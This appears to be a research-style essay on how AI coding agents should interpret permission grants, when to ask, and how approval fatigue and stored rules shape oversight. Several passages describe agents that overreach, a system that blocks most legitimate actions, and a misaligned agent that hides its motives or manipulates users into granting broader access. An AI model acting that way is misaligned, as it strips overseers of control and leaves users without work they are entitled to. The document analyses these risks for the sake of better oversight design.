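The four readings of a grant rest partly on different assumptions about an empirical question: how much people usually intend to allow. The minimal reading blocks little that developers meant to allow if they nearly always mean something modest, but the maximal reading is accurate if they mean "do whatever it takes".

The evidence on what people mean by the permissions they give is mostly indirect. None of the studies described here measures what people intend by permissions like "handle the git tasks". They also don't test how people understand consent to a search or an errand they give a colleague, which might have served as comparisons.

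### Judging what an instruction covers

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) comes closest to a direct study of what people mean by the permissions they give. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. Three computer science students judged whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

In twelve pairs of scenarios, the context and the action stay the same, but one user requests the action and the other requests something narrower. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. One user has told it to do that, while the other has only asked it to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back. The students' votes to act fell from 80.6% for the direct requests to 52.8% for the narrower ones, and in eight of the twelve narrower versions the majority still wanted the agent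 to go ahead. If they had read instructions minimally, they would rarely have voted to act on the narrower requests. Ten language models judging the same scenarios were much stricter, with their rates of choosing to act falling by at least 78 percentage points.

Three students are a tiny sample, and they were judging for imaginary users, so they wouldn't have to deal with the agent's mistakes. They also often disagreed, splitting two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios with a majority answer. They were less permissive in the benchmark's eight boundary cases, which involve jobs such as cleaning up storage and trimming subscriptions. In six of those, the majority wanted the agent to ask first.

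*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studies how willing people are to involve AI in various everyday tasks, but that willingness doesn't show what a particular instruction covers. Someone may be happy to delegate the shopping and still object if the agent changes the brand of coffee.

### What people object to afterwards

Complaints offer some evidence about limits that users never stated. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent had departed from what its user expected, and found 6,623. The agent had taken on work outside the task in 7.5% of these cases, and had taken a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. Only 1.2% were complaints that an agent had asked unnecessarily.

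People are probably more likely to post on Reddit about an agent deleting a file than about one asking an annoying question, so Reddit reports alone don't show that people intend narrow permissions. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found essentially no correlation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many of the 73 had experienced it.

Other studies do suggest that users care about scope, not just results. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), an earlier study by Pochampally and two colleagues, found that students who regretted delegating objected to unauthorised actions rather than incorrect output. According to Mittal and colleagues, this happened even when the students rated the result as successful. So an agent can't assume that a good result will make up for an unauthorised action.

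In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Some interviewees wouldn't let an agent run any git operations on its own. For them, even the commit in row 1 of the git table might need separate permission.

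Developers also differ a lot from one another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. For example, about half gave agents a lot of independence in testing, but 12% supervised it closely. An agent would apparently learn more about how much independence it has from knowing the developer than from knowing the kind of work, although the two together leave about 70% of the variation unexplained.

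### Decisions about personal data

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence about which personal information people let an agent use. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant considered 20 requests. For each piece of data involved, they chose between sharing it always, sharing it this time, withholding it this time and never sharing it. In five of the requests, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

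Context had a large effect on how often participants chose "always". They chose it 55.6% of the time for entertainment but 22.2% for finance. Within travel, they chose it 43.9% of the time when the request involved a calendar and 17.8% when it involved cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

Individuals were fairly consistent when little was at stake. In each of two categories, entertainment and smart home devices, about 85% of people either allowed everything or refused everything. Only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel.

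Among pairs of participants who saw the same requests, 69.7% made similar choices for at least 60% of the data types. But participants split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details, so other people's choices are a poor guide to whether a particular user would share a password.

Many participants shared more data than the task required. Even when they had correctly judged that a piece of data was unnecessary, they shared it 37.6% of the time. People who allow something don't necessarily think the task needs it.

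The researchers then built a model to predict these choices from a participant's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions, which covered only 25.9% of the decisions. The test also left out every answer other than "always" and "never", and those made up more than half of all answers. Predicting "always" every time would have been right 69% of the time in this test. The model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%, when it had none of a participant's earlier answers. Adding their answers to between one and four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

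### Rules that people write for themselves

A system could let people set their own limits in advance instead of predicting what they want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that organized their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

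One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. A third group of 35 first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% in the first group and 53.9% in the second. The difference from the first group was statistically significant, but the difference from the second was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

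They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules didn't decide in advance whether an action was allowed. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they usually approved it. The table shows how often each group approved the seven actions when asked.

| Overreaching action | Approved every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
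| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Some of the gap arises because participants who chose "never" didn't see a prompt, so those who did were more willing to approve. That can't be the whole explanation, because when automatic decisions are also counted, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first.

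The airport call shows how hard it is for researchers to decide what counts as overreach. Yan counted it as overreach because the user hadn't requested it, but nearly everyone approved it, so it may have been a welcome extra. Approval for deleting the timesheet is harder to explain that way, because the deletion was permanent and had nothing to do with the trip. Participants still approved it in 42% of prompts.

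Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" but later received a prompt because their rule was "ask", and in 24 of those cases they approved the action. They may have had good reasons, or saying yes may have been easier because no real money or messages were involved.

### How often developers click "approve"

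Developers using Claude Code approve far more than Yan's participants did. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that they approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure Salerno and colleagues cite. By August, Anthropic put it at 97%. The company attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people facing repeated prompts stop paying close attention. Users seem more critical when they have something larger to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

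In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans and published an experiment in support of the change. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it was harmless.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect from approval fatigue.

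Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison probably favours the classifier. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects than they were in an environment created for the study, where a destructive command could not damage their work. The commands were also clearly dangerous. The classifier did much worse in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, where it had to work out which branches or jobs the user had authorised.

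Developers' own accounts also suggest that many don't look closely at permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' developer survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who reviewed the agent's code carefully were almost as likely to do this (61%). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident did it more often than those who hadn't.

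### What an acceptance shows

Some of those approvals are genuine agreement. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Some permissions come from people who can't tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a developer who reads the prompt carefully may not know what will happen. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

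Salerno and colleagues found that 57.0% of respondents were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Someone who approves an action out of trust is relying on the agent to keep to the task, so the agent should not treat that trust as permission to go further.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Users approve 97% of prompts in normal use, and the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a dangerous command was almost as likely to be approved as an ordinary one. Refusals are more informative. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, about four and a half times the 3% rate at which users refuse prompts in normal use. The comparison is only approximate because the figures come from different people in different settings, but it supports Salerno and colleagues' warning that software shouldn't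 treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

Even a careful approval doesn't show what the original instruction covered. A developer who approves a force-push is giving permission for it then, whether or not "handle the git tasks" already included it. A researcher who wanted to know what the instruction meant would have to ask the developer before the agent asked for approval.

Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Developers could type a short instruction to an agent on a real project, then mark which of a dozen possible actions they had meant to allow. A colleague who knew only what the agent knew could then guess which actions the developer had marked. The developers' answers would show how much they meant to allow, and comparing them with the colleagues' guesses would show how often even a reasonable reader misjudges what was meant.

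## When an agent should ask, and how far the answer reaches

An agent that might have misjudged what the developer meant can ask, but a developer who has to answer a dozen questions about the git tasks might as well have done them by hand. A question is worth asking only if the agent is fairly likely to be wrong or a mistake would do a lot of damage. The agent also has to interpret the answer, because a "yes" permits some actions and not others.

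### A small model of the decision

Suppose an agent is considering a single action. Let p be the probability that the grant covers it, B the benefit if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of asking. The agent has three options:

- Acting is worth pB − (1−p)L on average.
- Refraining is worth 0.
- Asking is worth pB − c, provided the developer always answers correctly, because the agent then acts only when the grant covers the action.

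Asking is therefore better than acting when (1−p)L exceeds c, and better than refraining when pB exceeds c. An agent should ask only if both are true, which means p lies between c/B and 1 − c/L.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds could change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should be surer before opening it then.

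To apply the model to git, we can measure everything in minutes of people's time and assume a question takes 3 minutes. These figures are invented, but the comparisons don't depend much on the exact values. For committing the login repair, let p be 0.98, B 10 and L 1, since undoing a local commit is easy. The expected loss from acting is 0.02 minutes, so the agent should commit without asking. It shouldn't ask even if it is much less sure, because a mistaken commit would waste only 1 minute, less than the question would take.

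Now suppose the developer has typed "clean up old branches" and the agent is considering deleting some from the remote. Let p be 0.7, B be 10 and L be 480, a day of a colleague's work. Then (1−p)L is 144 and pB is 7. Both exceed 3, so the agent should ask. Deleting without asking would make sense only if the agent were more than 99.4% sure.

If the developer typed only "handle the git tasks", p for the same deletion might be 0.05. Then pB is 0.5, which is too low to justify a question, so the agent should neither delete the branches nor ask about them. It can mention them in its final report.

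A fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would get some of these cases wrong. An agent following it would ask about a harmless commit when 85% sure, but go ahead with a remote deletion when 95% sure, even though the expected loss is still 24 minutes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closer to the model above. Its agent estimates what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to each question it could ask, and asks only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden on the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

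However, Dong and colleagues told their agent the value of each outcome. A coding agent has to estimate L itself, and current agents seem bad at this, since they ask about missing targets but rarely about danger.

An agent can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose. An agent that is unsure about deleting branches can list the ones that look abandoned.

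### When people approve without looking

The model so far assumes that the developer stops every action the grant doesn't cover. Suppose instead that they stop such an action with probability d. The expected value of asking is then pB − (1−p)(1−d)L − c, and asking is better than acting only when (1−p)dL exceeds c.

The table gives the value of each option in minutes, first for a developer who catches everything and then for one who catches 17%. Anthropic's testers caught roughly that share of dangerous commands early in a session. Refraining is always worth 0.

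| Action | p | B | L | Act | Ask, d = 1 | Ask, d = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the repair | 0.98 | 10 | 1 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Push the updated `main` | 0.90 | 30 | 60 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| Delete remote branches after "clean up old branches" | 0.70 | 10 | 480 | −137.0 | 4.0 | −115.5 |
| Delete remote branches after "handle the git tasks" | 0.05 | 10 | 480 | −455.5 | −2.5 | −381.0 |

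The developer's inattention makes pushing to `main` better than asking first, because the question still takes 3 minutes but now prevents only about one minute of expected loss. After "clean up old branches", asking about the deletion is still better than deleting, but leaving the branches alone is better than either. With these figures, asking would be better than leaving them alone only if the developer caught more than 97% of wrong deletions.

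Approval fatigue is therefore a reason to stop asking about minor steps and to avoid drastic ones unless the developer has clearly requested them.

The agent can also influence d. Each needless prompt makes it easier for the developer to approve the next one without reading it, so the burden of a question is greater than the 3 minutes it takes to answer. A question such as "which of these four branches may I delete, given that two belong to colleagues?" should get more attention than a yes-or-no prompt, because the developer has to choose.

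### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known AI safety model that uses the same reasoning. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U.

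A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so proposing the action is never worse on average than acting immediately or switching itself off. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of the expected good it would give up by switching itself off and the expected harm it would risk by acting immediately. If U can only be B or −L, these amounts are pB and (1−p)L. The small model above is therefore an off-switch game in which proposing lowers the payoff by c, and the agent should ask when Δ exceeds c.

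The incentive disappears if the robot is certain about U, because the human's decision can't teach it anything. It also depends on how well the human decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the expected loss from being overruled by someone whose decision doesn't depend on the action's value. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler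 an off switch.

A developer who approves everything is a poor judge in a different way. Their π is close to 1 whatever the action, so π′ is close to zero. If the action looks good on average, both terms are close to zero and even a quick question isn't worth asking. If it looks bad on average, Δ is roughly −|μ| because the developer will approve it anyway, and the agent does better to refrain. The table shows the same two effects.

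Designers can't solve this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot designed this way defers more but achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game also differs from the git problem in that a robot has no reason to wait for approval if it is sure its action would benefit the human. In the git problem, predicting that the developer would approve doesn't give the agent permission, so p has to be the probability that the grant covers the action, not the probability that the developer would be better off.

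### Obeying an answer that looks wrong

Sometimes the agent asks, gets an answer and thinks the developer has made a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar case, in which a human gives a robot an order at each step and some of the orders are mistakes. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers what the human cares about from all the orders so far, then does what seems best by that standard.

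If the second robot's model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the human ever makes mistakes. When the human makes more mistakes, the second robot's eventual advantage is larger, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

The advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. Suppose an agent thinks developers care only about working code and a tidy history. It asks to combine ten commits into one, and the developer says no. By the agent's standards this is a mistake, but the developer more likely has a reason the agent hasn't considered,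 such as an auditor who wants to see each change.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice such gaps in its model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order but checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had received that order first. With one common method of inference, a robot with a complete model should nearly always obey a first order, because almost any order makes sense for somebody. If the robot finds that it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying after the trial. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with incomplete models and didn't harm the others.

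An agent that doubts a "yes" can hold off and explain why. It can also explain its case again when it doubts a "no", but its doubts don't give it permission to act.

### What clarifying questions gain and cost

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents incomplete versions of standard programming problems and found that letting them question a user improved their performance by up to 74%. But the models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they were unreliable at deciding when to ask.

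Telling a model to ask doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers instead train models with two rewards, one for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely and one for asking when the request is ambiguous. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), an earlier test of ten models found that they asked too little and that the problem got worse as conversations went on. Another test it cites found that agents tend to make up missing details.

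The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. In one benchmark, when the missing piece was the goal, the success rate was 0.40 without an answer, 0.78 with an answer a tenth of the way through, and 0.44 with one at the halfway point. Answers about inputs, such as which data to use, stayed useful for longer. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the coding benchmark, learning about a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

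Gulati and colleagues counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts worked. That standard is reasonable for writing code but unsuitable for permissions. A careful second attempt doesn't bring back a branch that the first one deleted, so asking about permission is useful only before the agent acts.

Models left to choose their own timing asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that in complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it.

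An agent that neither acts nor asks can also waste the user's time. In UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues found that when agents didn't act, they almost never refused outright. They either asked a question or failed silently. After a silent failure, a developer who had stepped away would return to find neither a result nor a question.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete programming tasks, warns that extra questions can take up the user's time without improving the result, and that the answers can fill the agent's context with irrelevant material.

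When one person supervises several agents, one agent's question can also delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, continue with other work, or ask a person who answers one question at a time. Suppose two agents can't continue without an answer, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total penalty. A policy that takes these delays into account cut total penalties by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

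In the same model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. At lunchtime, for example, the git agent could leave a question about merging into `main`, then commit the repair and push `login-fix` while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search first. Wang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't judge agents solely by how rarely they ask.

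In their model, the person's answers are always correct, so d is 1. The model also suits missing facts better than missing permission. An agent can often find out from a project's history whether the team reviews small repairs, but a search is much less likely to reveal that a colleague no longer wants a branch.

### What a "yes" covers

The wording of the question largely determines what a "yes" covers. A yes to "may I delete the local branch `old-header`?" covers one branch, while a yes to "shall I tidy up?" is about as vague as "handle the git tasks", so asking has achieved little. A useful question specifies the action, the object and any unusual method.

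How far an answer reaches also depends on what the developer believed when giving it. If the agent's connection fails while it is pushing a branch, permission to push reasonably covers a second attempt, since nothing relevant has changed. But if Git blocks the deletion of `old-header` because the branch has unmerged work, the developer may have said yes because they thought the work was already in `main`. The agent should report the unmerged work and ask again before forcing the deletion.

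Permission to delete `old-header` doesn't cover `old-footer`, even though the names are similar. The developer may have remembered what was on one branch and know nothing about the other. Repeated approvals are better evidence of what the developer wants, but people also keep approving requests after they have stopped reading them. After five approvals, the agent can ask whether it may delete the remaining merged branches without asking about each one. If the developer agrees, the agent has explicit permission and doesn't need to infer it from past approvals, and the developer has to answer only one more question instead of ten.

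### How products store approvals

Systems differ in how much permission they keep after a person says yes. PAuth keeps none once the task is finished, whereas Claude Code lets people save approvals as rules. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes the software as of November, when saved approvals went into a settings file for one person and one project. The team's shared rules were in another file, and an organisation's managed settings overrode both.

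Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require it to ask, then rules that allow the action. The first matching rule decides, even if a later one is narrower. A team that denies all pushes therefore can't make an exception by allowing pushes to `login-fix`. In conversation, "don't push anything" followed by "push `login-fix`" would normally create that exception. Stored rules are less flexible than speech, but their effect is easier to predict.

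When a developer approves a plan in Claude Code, the option they choose also sets how the software will check later actions. The agent may continue in auto mode, have its edits accepted automatically, or wait for the developer to review each edit. Soldani warns that approving a plan doesn't mean approving every method of carrying it out.

Resuming a session in the terminal doesn't restore the mode that skips permission prompts, so the developer has to enable it again. It does restore plan mode, in which the agent normally can't edit source files until the developer approves a plan. This difference makes sense because losing a restriction is usually more dangerous than losing a permission.

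When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it may drop limits the user stated there. It rereads the project's main instruction file from disk afterwards, so a limit such as "leave `main` alone" is safer in that file. But the model can fail to follow the file, so Soldani recommends a permission rule or a hook for any limit that must hold.

### Rules about order and conditions

Developers' written instructions often make permission depend on what has already happened. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) examined instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub projects. 90% of the projects had rules about the order of steps, such as not committing before running the tests. More than 40% had conditions, such as allowing internet access only to query an official service.

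FAVA uses a language model to translate such instructions into a structured form, and a logic solver then checks each action before the agent carries it out. The rule "commit only if the tests passed" becomes

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests passed, v)

which means that the agent may commit at step v only if an earlier step established that the tests passed. This leaves one loophole for honest mistakes. If the agent edits the code after the tests pass, an earlier step has still established that they passed, although nobody has tested the new version. The rule needs to refer to a test of the code that the agent is about to commit.

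FAVA also shows what happens when a system never asks. If the solver finds no violation but the request still looks sensitive or ambiguous, FAVA blocks the action. It made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases, but in most of them the right decision was to block. In the two largest sets, it blocked 69 of the 72 cases that it should have allowed.

### Passing the task to a subagent

A coding agent can start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work. Under the Restatement, an agent needs authority from the principal to appoint a subagent and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A developer who uses a product with subagents has probably accepted that the agent may divide the work, but the agent can't pass on more permission than it received.

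That limit is easily lost when a main agent hands a task to a subagent. Anthropic points out that the subagent receives the task as though it were the user's own message, so an instruction to delete four branches looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task at the handover, when it is still clear that the main agent chose it. It checks the subagent's actions again at the end, in case text the subagent read had hijacked it. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode attaches a warning to the results.

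Subagents in Claude Code also generally inherit the main session's permission mode. If the main session accepts edits automatically, for example, the subagent can't choose a stricter mode. But the mode determines only how closely the software checks the subagent. The subagent can't learn from it that the developer said "leave `footer` for now", so the main agent should pass on the developer's own words along with the task.

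### When authority ends

In agency law, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, so permission can expire even if nobody withdraws it. Under the Restatement, authority ends at any limit the principal and agent agreed on, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. Suppose the developer approves deleting the `old-header` branch on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague adds new work to it. The saved approval still matches the command, but the agent no longer has authority to delete it.

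A principal can also revoke authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. In Claude Code, for example, notice can be delayed because a message the developer types while a tool is running normally reaches the model only when that tool finishes. Pressing Esc stops the current action immediately but doesn't undo changes the agent has already made.

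## Which default reading best serves oversight

An agent can't ask about every ambiguous permission, so it needs a default way to read the rest. A company could choose the default that gets the most work done, or the one that best serves oversight, meaning the principal's ability to predict, see, correct and stop what the agent does. Agents will misread some permissions under any default, and good oversight limits the damage.

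### Four tests

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrive at a similar standard from computer security. They want a person to be able to delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. For a single action, oversight comes down to four tests:

- **Predict:** could the principal tell from their own instruction that the agent would do this?
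- **See:** would the principal find out about it without going to look?
- **Correct:** having found out, could they undo it before it does much harm?
- **Stop:** is there a later point at which halting the agent would still prevent the harm?

The table applies these tests to the case of the developer who typed "handle the git tasks" and went to lunch, assuming the agent leaves no report. It omits the literal reading, which fails the first test because it permits some git action without specifying which one.

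| | Action | Readings that allow it | Predict | See | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commit the repair | Minimal, reasonable, maximal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before a push |
| 2 | Push `login-fix` | Reasonable, maximal | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Yes, before a merge |
| 3 | Merge into the local `main` | Maximal; reasonable on some teams | On some teams | Yes | Yes | Yes, before a push |
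| 4 | Push the updated `main` | Maximal; reasonable on some teams | On some teams | Yes | Partly | No |
| 5 | Delete merged local branches | Maximal | No | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| 6 | Delete the unfinished branch | Maximal | No | Perhaps not | For a time | No |
| 7 | Delete `login-fix` from the remote after the merge | Maximal; reasonable on some teams | On some teams | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
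| 8 | Delete the colleagues' old branches | Maximal | No | Perhaps not | Usually, for a time | No |
| 9 | Tidy `login-fix` and force-push it | Maximal; reasonable on some teams | On some teams | Perhaps not | For a time | No |
| 10 | Force-push over `main` | Maximal | No | When a colleague runs into it | Not reliably | No |
| 11 | Skip the failing hook | Maximal, unless the hook counts as a ban | No | Perhaps not | Yes, while the commit is local | Yes, before a push |
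| 12 | Push with the release token | Maximal, unless the token's purpose counts as a ban | No | Perhaps not | No | No |

Only the maximal reading allows the actions in rows 5, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 12, and the developer would not have predicted any of them. Some destroy nothing but are hard to detect. For example, a commit made with `--no-verify` looks like any other because Git doesn't record that a hook was skipped.

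Most git commands finish before even a developer at the keyboard could interrupt them, so the last test depends on whether the agent pauses between steps. A minimal reader pauses after the commit, while a maximal reader may run through the merge, the push and the deletions without stopping.

The minimal reading passes all four tests on the one action it allows. The developer may be surprised that the agent hasn't pushed, but they can see this and push in a few seconds. The reasonable reading matches their expectations better if the agent has judged the team's habits correctly.

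### The argument from unequal errors

The main argument for reading narrowly compares what happens when each kind of reader is wrong:

1. If an agent reads a grant too narrowly, the principal gets a question or finds the task unfinished.
2. If it reads the grant too broadly, the principal may learn of the mistake only after the harm.
3. A mistake usually costs less if the principal learns of it early.
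4. So an agent in doubt should read narrowly.

Following this reasoning, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told agents to err on the side of caution when a user's goals were unclear, and to minimise any irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. If two of the document's highest-ranking rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing.

The first premise fails if the agent neither acts nor tells anyone, as agents in UnderSpecBench sometimes did. Requiring a report mostly solves that. But Claude's constitution says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and an omission can do damage that a report doesn't prevent. If the developer's laptop dies during lunch and the agent hasn't pushed `login-fix`, the only copy of the repair may be gone. If the login bug lets strangers into customers' accounts, every hour of delay leaves those accounts exposed.

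Stopping halfway can be worse than either acting or refusing. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. Similarly, an agent should settle whether it may force-push before it rewrites the commits on its local `login-fix` branch. If it rewrites them first and then decides that it may not, it leaves conflicting local and remote versions of the branch.

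The second premise also applies to fewer actions than it seems to. Many overly broad actions are easy to notice and undo, such as an extra commit that corrects a spelling mistake. The argument gives strong reason to prefer a narrow reading when an action would be hard to notice or reverse, but little reason otherwise.

### An interpreter with something to gain

When an agent interprets a permission, it also decides how much freedom it has. A broad reading gives it more ways to finish the task. That reading is riskiest when the agent's goals differ from the principal's, because it also gives the agent more room to pursue its own goals, which the principal may be unable to detect.

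Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, misjudge the blast radius, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Auto mode blocks the action whatever the reason. A narrow reading has a similar advantage, since nobody has to work out the agent's motives to decide that the grant didn't cover the action.

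A rule that agents must read permissions narrowly helps whoever checks them, even though a misaligned agent won't follow it. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't require trusting the good sense of whoever follows them. If an agent deletes remote branches, an auditor can quickly establish that the developer never mentioned them. It would take longer to establish that no reasonable agent would have inferred permission to delete them, and there would be more room for excuses.

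Checking an agent's actions also complements reading its reasoning. Anthropic points out that a model could hide a bad motive and still get caught when its action breaks a rule. Another model's actions might look harmless while its written reasoning shows what it is trying to do.

An agent that reads its permissions narrowly could still gain broad access by asking for it in a misleading way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends restricting permissions to the minimum a task requires, but warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. For example, "May I remove stale references?" sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know that Git's references include branches. It would be safer for the harness to generate the question from the command itself and list the branches that would be deleted.

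### When narrowness leads people to switch checks off

An agent that reads its permissions narrowly asks for approval more often, and reviewers who tire of the requests approve them without reading or turn the checks off. An agent meant to give its principal more control could therefore end up less supervised than one that read its permissions more broadly.

People do turn checks off. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. OpenAI's 2025 text warned of the same problem when scopes are so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions.

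These figures don't show that a narrow reading must have this effect. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval based on the type of command, regardless of what the user requested. A developer who typed "run the tests" might still have to approve the command that ran them, even though the narrowest reading of the request would cover it. Some people may also have turned the prompts off because they were working in a disposable environment.

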